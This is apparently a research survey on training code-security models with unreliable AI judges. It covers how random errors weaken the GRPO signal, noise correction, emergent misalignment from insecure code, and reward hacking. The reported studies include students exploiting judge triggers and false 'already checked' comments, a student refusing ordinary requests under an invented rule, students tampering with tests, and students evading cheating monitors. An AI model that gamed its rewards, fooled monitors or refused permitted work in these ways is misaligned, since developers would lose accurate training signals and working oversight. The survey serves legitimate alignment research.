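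Part of what researchers call self-preference may come from labels that say who produced the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models rate sets of constraints for stories, which have no writing style to recognise. The preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had chosen each set. Labels alone raised the scores of sets marked as the judge's own and lowered the scores of the others, even when the labels were false. When Zhao and colleagues tested judges on code, a note about the judge's own model family had only a small effect in most cases. A judge that scores outputs during training normally sees no such label.

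None of these studies measures self-preference in security verdicts. Shared mistakes may also be a bigger problem than favouritism. A teacher and student from the same model family may both overlook the same missing check if they learned from similar code, and a judge can make that mistake without preferring anyone's style.

### What is known about security verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) made the most direct security measurement in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They gave eight models the same code in three languages and changed only the text around it. In one set of prompts, they attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. In another, they asked the model either to verify that the code met security standards or to identify threats. In a third, they said that an earlier analysis had marked the code as safe or vulnerable.

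All eight models changed some verdicts. The average difference between the reassuring and alarming versions was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Most models became more suspicious after an alarming cue, but a few reacted the other way to the author or the earlier verdict. Verdicts on weaknesses that require reasoning about what the code means were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as verdicts on those with an obvious pattern. A missing bounds check may well belong to the more susceptible group, because the judge has to notice something that is not there.

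The cues did not make the models better at finding vulnerabilities. Correct detections and false alarms rose and fell together, much as GPT-4o's acceptance of correct and wrong programs did in Moon and colleagues' experiment. A model that switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" often could not point to the real flaw. But the output format allowed only ten words of explanation, which may have limited the models' reasoning.

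The wording of the task had the largest effect, but the student cannot control it. An earlier verdict would normally come from the developer's own tools. The student could name an impressive author in a comment, but Shahriar and colleagues put the attribution in the prompt, so their result does not show how well a comment would work.

Liu and Gao tested a more specific kind of claim. They took pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul and added notes that appeared to come from a static analyser. Some notes falsely stated that the check missing from the vulnerable version was present, and others that the check in the fixed version was missing. The study covered 916 pairs and eleven model configurations.

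False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it. The models tended to look for a check and find it when a note described it as missing, but they were less likely to look when a note described it as present. False assurances are worse for a reward because a judge misled by one accepts vulnerable code.

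A student could write a similar assurance as a comment, such as that the caller has already checked the index. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) cites a study by Thornton in which comments arguing that code was safe had no significant overall effect on eight models, though they caused 28 individual misses. Thornton's benchmark had only 100 samples, so it could have been too small to detect a modest effect. According to other work that Liu and Gao review, comments written specifically to deceive a detector can do more damage.

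Thornton's result differs from the large effect that Moon and colleagues found for "correct code". The models and the judging task were both different, and a model looking for vulnerabilities may have more reason to distrust a claim of safety. The correctness figures therefore may not hold unchanged for security judges.

*SoK* (2025) tested six language models on C and C++ and found that changing names in the code could lead all of them to wrong security verdicts. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that some surface changes improved detection, apparently by removing misleading clues. It also found that reasoning models were more accurate on ordinary code but more sensitive to changes. In *SoK*, a model's accuracy on unaltered code had little relation to how well it coped with such changes, so the most accurate judge may not be the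 one least affected by them.

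## What wrong scores do to the student's learning

On average, the SecCoderX judge was much closer to chance than to a perfect judge, but the students it scored still became somewhat safer. How much a student can learn from such a judge depends on whether the judge's errors are random or follow a pattern.

A scoring error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the program is good or bad, and *systematic* if its probability also depends on something else, such as the type of weakness or a comment in the code. Nearly all the experiments on training with wrong scores use code correctness or mathematics, where researchers can compare the faulty reward with a reliable one.

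### How random errors weaken the signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Their argument concerns a single prompt, a reward of 1 or 0, and a large group of programs. It has three steps:

1. A secure program gets a 1 with probability 1 minus the false reject rate, and an insecure one gets a 1 with probability equal to the false accept rate. The difference between these probabilities is J.
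2. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from every program's reward. This lowers both kinds of program equally, so the difference is still J.
3. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. On average, the advantage of a secure program therefore exceeds that of an insecure one by J/σ.

Suppose half of the student's programs are insecure, and the judge has a false accept rate of 0.20 and a false reject rate of 0.55, both close to the SecCoderX judge's averages. Then J is 1 − 0.20 − 0.55 = 0.25. The judge rewards 45% of the secure programs and 20% of the insecure ones, or 32.5% of all programs, so σ is √(0.325 × 0.675) ≈ 0.47 and the gap is J / σ ≈ 0.53. A perfect judge would reward half of the programs, giving a σ of 0.5 and a gap of 2. With this judge, the student still moves in the right direction, but about a quarter as fast as it would with a perfect one.

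If p is the share of insecure programs and η is the learning rate, p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Insecure programs become rarer when J is positive and come to dominate when J is negative. When J is zero, training has no consistent direction. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice because the update compares secure programs with insecure ones and needs both, and because a probability near 0 or 1 is hard to change. If the student never writes a secure version, p is 1 and stays there, however good the judge is.

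The "rate or fate" in the title refers to the prediction that, as long as J is positive, random errors affect how fast the student learns but not where it ends up. The prediction assumes unlimited training, and it fails if training includes a KL penalty, a common term that discourages the student from drifting too far from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the student then settles at a lower success rate than it would with correct rewards. The errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the student stays closer to the original model.

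### Testing the prediction on code

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran real tests on each program and then flipped some of the results at random. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

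| False accept rate | False reject rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the training software may have contributed, because it gave no reward to answers over the length limit, which adds false rejects and lowers J. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy rewards would eventually have led to the same result as the correct ones.

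The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false accepts are the more damaging error. Their formula suggests a narrower conclusion, that false accepts are more damaging when most programs are wrong. About 87% of the model's first programs were wrong, so with a false accept rate of 70%, more than four-fifths of the rewards went to wrong programs. With false rejects only, rewards were rare but always went to correct programs. If every problem had started at the average success rate, the gap J/σ would have been 0.68 with false accepts and 1.56 with false rejects. Adjusting the calculation for the experiment's groups of only eight programs per problem gives 0.60 and 0.75, which is closer to the modest difference in the table.

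False rejects become the more harmful error when most of the student's programs are good, because few bad ones remain for the judge to accept. When half the programs are good, the two errors do equal harm. The main SecCoderX student wrote secure programs 48% of the time before training, so if its judge's errors were random, neither kind would have been clearly worse at the start. The general warning about false accepts applies best to hard tasks that the student usually fails.

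### Why some noise does little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a student can tolerate a good deal of one kind of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, where each problem has three tests and the reward is the share of tests the program passes. In the main experiment, they occasionally flipped every test result for the whole group of 16 programs, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. Training with correct rewards raised the model's average score on 90 other problems from 48.7 to 89.0 out of 100. The table shows how much lower the late-training score was with noise.

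| Groups flipped | J | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The intervals are wide, so 20% noise could have lowered performance by almost 3 points. They also cover only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from testing on just 90 problems.

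Flipping every score in a group is an unusually mild error. It reverses every advantage in the group, so if 20% of groups are flipped, 80% of updates push the student in the right direction and 20% push equally hard in the wrong one, which leaves 60% of the signal on average. If all the programs in a group are equally good, there are no advantages to reverse and the flip has no effect.

When the judge's errors are independent, equally secure programs can get different scores. If the student writes four secure versions of `get_value` and the judge wrongly rejects one, that version gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the results of individual programs 10% of the time, Qwen3 8B's final score was 86.3, compared with 88.3 when they flipped whole groups at the same rate and 88.4 with correct rewards. Flipping individual tests lowered the final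 score to 85.2. The figures for flipping individual programs and individual tests each come from only two runs.

The model Plesner and colleagues trained lost much less from a low J than the one Rad and colleagues trained. One likely reason is that Plesner and colleagues had only 374 training problems, so their model went through the set about 33 times, compared with two for Rad and colleagues' model. They drew new random errors on each pass, so correct rewards in other passes could offset a wrong one. Their model could also improve without learning to program better, because the errors never flipped the penalty for leaving out the code block.

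Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies between models and training set-ups. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics study in which Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 4 points when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. Qwen3-4B solved 25% of a set of mathematics problems after training with a false accept rate of 30% and a false reject rate of 40%, compared with 52% after training with correct rewards. Their training left out the usual clipping of updates, which may explain part of the loss.

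### Wrong answers the model already believes

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang challenged earlier claims that models learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. One earlier study had used a key meant to contain only wrong answers, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced itself. Zhu and Kang rechecked the key with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, and found that at least 16% of its answers were correct.

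They removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than when trained with correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller amounts of noise also lowered the score, starting with a 1.5-point loss when 10% of the answers were wrong.

The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one, because the wrong key contained mistakes the model already tended to make. The model's answers also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which rewards reinforce the model's existing errors and make it less likely to try other answers.

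Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from a dataset for translating plain language into database queries and corrected 372 of the reference queries. Five models trained on the original references scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

These results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues, who acknowledge that their noise does not model persistent blind spots. A wrong reference answer is the same in every pass through the data, so repetition reinforces the error instead of averaging it out.

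The simple theory fits the mathematics results less well. When every reference answer is wrong, a correct answer never earns a reward, so J cannot be positive on any problem. Training should therefore have made the model worse, but its first answers were slightly better. It may have learned to format its answers, which would hide some of the damage. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model did.

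A security judge could cause the same loop if it makes the same mistakes as the student. Suppose the student usually checks an array index against only the upper bound, and the judge accepts that as secure. The student then earns rewards for what it already does. This differs from Zhu and Kang's case because their answer key also rejected every correct answer, while this judge would still accept code that checks both bounds.

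### A teacher's blind spots

A teacher's errors are unlikely to be random. A language model misses a weakness for a reason, such as never having learned the relevant rule or being misled by a reassuring comment, and that reason will usually still apply the next time. Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the judges' combined votes were worth about two independent ones.

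An average J can therefore hide large differences between types of weakness. Suppose half of the training tasks involve injection flaws, on which the judge has a J of 0.5, and the other half involve missing bounds checks, on which its J is zero. The average is 0.25, the same as in the earlier example, but the student gets a useful signal only on injection flaws. More training would not help with bounds checks. The SecCoderX judge's J varied widely between test sets, and it may vary as much between types of weakness.

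J can also be negative for one type of weakness. Suppose a judge tends to rate the C function `strncpy` as safe, because the function limits how much text it copies, and `memcpy` as unsafe, because it copies however many bytes the program specifies. But `strncpy` can leave a string without the marker that ends it, so later code reads past the string's end, and `memcpy` is safe if the program has checked the length. If this judge accepts 90% of the flawed `strncpy` programs and 60% of the correct `memcpy` programs, its J on the task is −0.3, and training would push the student towards the flaw.

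This is an inference from Rad and colleagues' result for a single prompt. Their experiments used the same error rates for every prompt. A real student may also carry habits from one kind of task to another. Learning to check inputs for injection flaws could improve its array code, but a bad habit could spread the same way.

A blind spot can also change J during training, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge always accepts program A, with the complete check, and program B, with the upper-end check, and always rejects C and D, which have no check. At first, the student writes A 10% of the time, B 30%, and C or D 60%. The judge accepts all of the secure programs and a third of the insecure ones, so its J is 0.67. Training makes C and D rarer. Once they are gone, B is the only insecure program left, and the judge always accepts it, so J is zero. Every program now gets the same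 score, so the student can't learn anything more from the scores on this task.

The ratio of A to B in the student's outputs may even fall during training. Both programs get the same reward, but B appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often. In Rad and colleagues' model, the most common of several correct solutions eventually replaces the others, and the same mathematics applies to any set of programs that the judge always accepts. The student would still be better off than with no check, but its final state would depend on the judge's mistake as well as on how long it trained.

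### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, it is possible to adjust the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues use a formula from earlier work on mislabelled data:

corrected reward = (reward − false accept rate) / J

With the error rates from the first example, a reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.20) / 0.25 = 3.2, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.8. A secure program gets a 1 from the judge 45% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.45 × 3.2 − 0.55 × 0.8 = 1. For an insecure program, the average is 0.20 × 3.2 − 0.80 × 0.8 = 0. Any single reward may still be wrong, but the averages match those from a perfect judge.

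This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. It shifts and scales all the rewards in a group equally, and GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

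To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training data, planted mistakes in half of the correct answers, and counted the judge's errors. The gains in the Dr. GRPO experiments with real reward models were as follows:

| Task | Student | False accept / false reject | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 2% / 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
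| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 22% / 32% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 2% / 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 22% / 32% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Code | Qwen3-0.6B | 53% / 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Code | Llama-3.2-1B | 53% / 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The correction helped least with the reward model for code, whose J of 0.24 was the same as GPT-4.1's average on the security tests.

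Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. When El Mansouri and colleagues applied only the formula above, accuracy fell to 72.8%, from 76.5% with ordinary GRPO. The two set-ups are mathematically almost identical, so the drop more likely reflects variation between runs, and it is larger than several of the gains in the table. El Mansouri and colleagues instead take it as confirmation that both parts of the correction are necessary.

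In Dr. GRPO, correcting with a single pair of error rates divides every advantage by J. With a J of 0.25, the reward counts four times as much relative to the KL penalty, which can help if the penalty was limiting what the student learned. The correction does not change how the programs in a group rank, so if the judge scores A and B equally and C lower, A and B still get equal rewards and C still gets a lower one.

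The method also requires a positive J and assumes that the errors are random once the true answer is known. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the student's own, which would make the estimated rates wrong. Estimating J for a weak judge takes a lot of labelled code. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, about 3,500 secure and 3,500 insecure programs are enough to estimate a J of 0.25 to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence. PrimeVul's paired test set has 435 of each.

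Zhu and Kang tried a different correction and gave it the true error rates so that it would work as well as possible. With half of the mathematics answers wrong, it was no better than ordinary GRPO. On the database queries, models trained with it still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected references. Zhu and Kang attribute the failure to errors that depend on the question, and a teacher's blind spots would also cause errors of this kind. Separate error rates for each type of weakness might help with the differences between types, but they would still not distinguish A from B within one task. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest rates for different kinds of prompt as future work, which would have the same limitation.

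### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

A judge with many false accepts rewards insecure code, and training on insecure code can also affect a model's behavior outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary coding requests with vulnerable code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a larger relative of the main student in SRCode and SecCoderX. Training on secure code did not cause it, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

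Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini using a language model judge instructed to reward bad answers. They did this separately for insecure code and for health, legal and car maintenance advice. As training went on, the models increasingly expressed harmful intentions or recommended illegal or unethical acts. The effect was larger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. After being rewarded for insecure code, that version sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning.

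Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training data, including malicious ones. In their account, a malicious character would give consistently bad answers, so training on such answers strengthens that character and the rest of its behaviour. They found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that fit this account. Strengthening one of them made the normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

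An inaccurate security judge is a much weaker cause of misalignment than a judge designed to reward bad answers. As long as J is positive, the student gets more reward on average for secure code than for insecure code. The proportion of insecure code also matters. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of secure and insecure code, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the examples were insecure.

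The origin of the code may also matter. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, written by human developers, and found misalignment below 1% after excluding models that had become incoherent. A student's ordinary oversights are probably more like these functions than like code a model wrote to be insecure on purpose, so false accepts are unlikely to cause broad misbehaviour. However, none of these experiments trained a student with an inaccurate security judge.

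Later results are less consistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the effect depends on the model, the subject of the training data and the format of the answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), training on insecure code led to misaligned answers only 1.75% to 5.25% of the time, compared with none before training. The educational version was no safer, at 4.5% to 7.25%, so a harmless reason for writing insecure code may not always prevent the effect.

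The damage can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced general misalignment almost as well, but that model wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

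## When the student learns what the judge rewards

The student can learn to cause systematic judge errors that depend on something it writes, such as a comment or a familiar-looking check, but it cannot learn to cause random ones. A false accept that the student can learn to cause is *exploitable*, and the feature that causes it is its *trigger*.

Suppose the student writes four versions of `get_value`. None of them checks the index, but one has a comment claiming that the caller has already checked it, and the judge marks that version secure because of the comment. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the version with the comment has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. The code is the same in all four and the advantages add up to zero, so their effects on the probability of the shared code roughly cancel. The comment becomes more likely, and it appears in more of the student's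 programs. Once every version has it, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. By then the judge accepts every insecure program the student writes for this task, even if the judge rarely made this mistake on a test set before training.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic scorer

The clearest experiments on exploitable errors use arithmetic, where software can check every answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The scorer compared each answer with the correct one but had one planted error. The table shows the percentage of 500 new problems that the models solved in one attempt after training. Before training, they solved 20.6% and 16.2% with the same sampling settings as in training.

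| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of the wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points. Accepting every answer that contained "Certainly" lowered it by 21.3 points, and accepting every answer that contained "python" left both models almost unable to solve the problems.

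The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote around them. With "Certainly", a model put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Soon nearly every answer earned the full reward, so the reward no longer pushed the model to improve. With "python", a model began to write Python-like code followed by an invented result instead of doing the arithmetic, and this also earned the full reward.

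The scorer that accepts nearly correct answers resembles a security judge that accepts program B's half-right check. By about step 50 of 500, the scorer was accepting almost everything, and the models stopped improving well short of the level they reached with correct scoring. Egashira and colleagues then changed the scorer to accept wrong answers on only one side of the correct one, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

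Systematic false rejects were less harmful because the models could learn to avoid them. When the scorer rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

The main results held across three runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the task was simple and the judge mostly had one error at a time, whereas a real judge has many errors that may interact.

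### Which triggers take over

To predict the effect of a trigger, Egashira and colleagues measure how often it goes with good work. The *conditional advantage* of a trigger t is

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t

where A*(y) is the advantage the output would have if the scorer made no mistakes. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others for the same prompt, and negative if they tend to be worse. Among the four array functions, the upper-end check appears in program A, with a true advantage of +1.73, and in program B, with −0.58. Its conditional advantage is therefore (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 ≈ +0.58.

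The other factor is how often the student produces the trigger before training. Egashira's team trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These are four of the phrases:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
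| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau, even when they were less common at the start. When phrases with a negative conditional advantage were common, rewarding them reinforced bad answers and the model collapsed. When they were less common, the model learned to do the arithmetic without them and the planted error had little effect.

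In their survey, Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that the damage follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. The product is a useful guide, but it doesn't give the exact size of the loss. It is −0.008 for "let me verify", where the model solved 89% of the problems, and only about twice as large, −0.017, for "reason step by", where the model solved 2%. The sign also matters, because a small positive product led to a plateau, while a small negative one did little harm.

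To exploit an error in the scorer, the student must also be able to produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the scorer had no error.

A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" fooled the scorer half of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with correct scores. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage as Egashira defines it does not depend on how often the scorer is fooled. More likely, the models did not exploit the trigger because it earns only about 0.5 on average, while a model that has learned to solve 85% of the problems earns 0.85 by answering honestly.

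This explanation is less reassuring for security. On the labelled test sets, the SecCoderX judge passed only about 41% of harmless code. If the judge is as strict with the student's programs, a trick that fools it half of the time would earn more reward than writing secure code.

### Preferences planted in a language model judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added errors to a language model judge's scores. The tasks were following instructions and answering health questions, not writing code. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a list of criteria. A second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had one irrelevant feature: certain words, a particular format, blessing phrases or praise for the answer itself. Because the two scores were separate, the researchers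 could see when the student, Qwen3-4B, began to earn the bonus without giving better answers.

Four features and two kinds of task made eight settings. The student exploited the bonus in six of them, starting after 68 to 478 training steps. It never did so for blessing phrases in instruction following or for the format in health answers, possibly because it hardly ever produced these features there.

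How soon the student began exploiting a feature depended on whether the feature accompanied good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers are more likely than unsuccessful ones to have the feature. In instruction following, the student began exploiting the preferred words after 116 steps (odds ratio 1.09), the format after 301 (0.86) and self-praise after 478 (0.53). On the health questions, exploitation of the three began after 68, 91 and 460 steps, with odds ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57. There are only six cases, but they fit the arithmetic result that a trigger spreads more easily when it accompanies good answers.

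Self-praise, the feature the student was slowest to adopt in instruction following, did the most damage on both tasks. Training on health questions without any bonus raised the student's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With bonuses for the other two features that the student exploited in health answers, it scored 43.2 and 44.4, slightly higher than before training.

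In most settings, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the starting point, so a developer who checks the student's outputs only occasionally could miss the change until it is nearly complete.

### Training with real judges

Plesner and colleagues also did two runs without planting errors in the judges. The student and the Python problems were the same as in their experiments with random errors, but here a judge read each solution and predicted which tests it would pass. The reward was the share of tests the judge predicted the solution would pass. The table shows the student's results on real tests for the problems kept for evaluation.

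| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

The student started at 0.487, so it improved with both judges. With the smaller judge, it peaked early, at step 39, then got worse while the judge's scores kept rising. This pattern is consistent with reward hacking, but Plesner and colleagues caution that they have not identified any particular trick. The judge's scores are for the training problems and the real test results are for other problems, so the two curves are not directly comparable. The researchers also did only one run with each judge. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct solutions, but the solutions the smaller one accepted were less often correct.

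Other studies have found clearer cases. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which 94% of a student's outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted as an answer. In another, on mathematics, students collapsed within about 170 steps in 5 of 10 runs, mostly by giving empty answers.

Across 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a scorer errs than on whether the student can find the error and reproduce it. Some systematic errors stay harmless. For example, when incomplete tests accepted some wrong Python programs, the training reward rose by 8.37 points, but performance on other problems barely changed and the false accepts did not become more common over 800 steps. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

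A judge's accuracy before training is at best a rough guide to whether it will improve the student. In one of the surveyed studies, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the student worse, and judges with 92% or more made it better. But SecCoderX's students wrote somewhat safer code even though its judge's average J of 0.22 corresponds to an accuracy of about 61% on a balanced test.

#### When the student also fools the larger model

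A developer might hope to catch reward hacking by having a larger model check the student's work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested a set-up in which a large model both taught the judges and assessed the students. The tasks were general requests to a chat assistant, not security or code correctness.

The large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the large model's reasoning and then practised with reinforcement learning. Once trained, each judge supplied the reward for student models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The large model then scored the students' answers to 1,000 new requests.

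Students hacked every judge that scored without reasoning, at sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They eventually received close to the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from the large model fell. With bigger judges, this happened later and the large model's scores peaked higher, but neither a bigger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Students trained with the reasoning judges seemed to do much better. The large model's scores rose slowly at first, then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these students, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them and praised its own refusal. The large model gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn about the pattern. The same student beat a reference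 model in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

The judges' agreement with the large model on a fixed set of answers did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and students hacked it in the ordinary way. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, and its students fooled the large model as well. A judge of the same size that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the large model, scored 85.1, and its students earned high scores from it but not from the large model.

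Imitating the large model's reasoning therefore seems to have made the small judge's weaknesses more like the large model's, so a trick that worked on one also worked on the other. If the same happens with code, GPT-4.1 would be a poor choice for checking SecCoderX's students, because their judge learned from GPT-4.1's reasoning.

### Countermeasures tested during training

The most direct countermeasure is to train the judge on the outputs that fool it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, this reduced the average number of false accepts during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs. A few very bad runs account for much of that difference, since the medians were 168 and 40. On two sets of problems, the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. However, a new search found other triggers, which the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to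 31% of the time. The experiment used only one pair of student and judge.

Another option is to use a trusted scorer for some of the training steps, as Egashira and colleagues did with their arithmetic models. When the planted error would otherwise have caused a plateau, correct scores on one step in ten were mostly enough to keep the model improving, though more slowly. With the "python" error, correct scores on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took correct scores on every second step.

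In most cases, the models learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic, so the faulty scorer accepted everything and gave equal rewards to the whole group. The steps that used the faulty scorer then had no effect, and the models learned only from the steps that used the trusted one. For security, the trusted scorer could be a set of tests that attack the program. Covering a tenth of SecCoderX's tasks would require tests for 2,400 tasks, 16 times the number of scenarios in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*.

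A third approach adds a monitor for cheating and penalises whatever it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on programming problems where Qwen3-4B could earn the reward by tampering with the tests. One monitor was a 235-billion-parameter language model that read the student's answer. Another was a probe, a small classifier that read the student's internal activations. With either monitor, most of the ten runs still ended in cheating.

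Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose errors were random. At accuracies of 70% and 90%, these simulated monitors matched or outperformed the real ones, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training. Unlike the real monitors' errors, random ones had no pattern for the student to learn. With the simulated monitor at 90% accuracy, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

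The student's cheating answers more often included explanations and apparent justifications when the language model monitor was in use. The monitor missed such answers slightly more often, but the correlations were very weak, so these features probably explain only a small part of its failures.

An earlier pilot of the same experiment, with only three runs per setting, compared penalties with filtering, which removes flagged programs from the update. Without a monitor, the trained students cheated on 79% of test problems. With a monitor that was always right, cheating fell to about zero under penalties and 0.9% under filtering. With a language model that was right only about half the time, penalties still gave some protection, but two of the three runs with filtering ended in cheating. Penalties discourage cheating, whereas filtering only keeps flagged programs out of the update. This leaves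 fewer programs in the update, so each cheat that the monitor misses has more influence. However, an inaccurate monitor also penalises programs that don't cheat, and in the pilot this made the students worse at programming than filtering did.

Penalties worked less well in the ten-run study than in the pilot, but the ten-run study also used different monitors and trained for twice as long. The longer training may have given the students more time to learn to evade the monitors.

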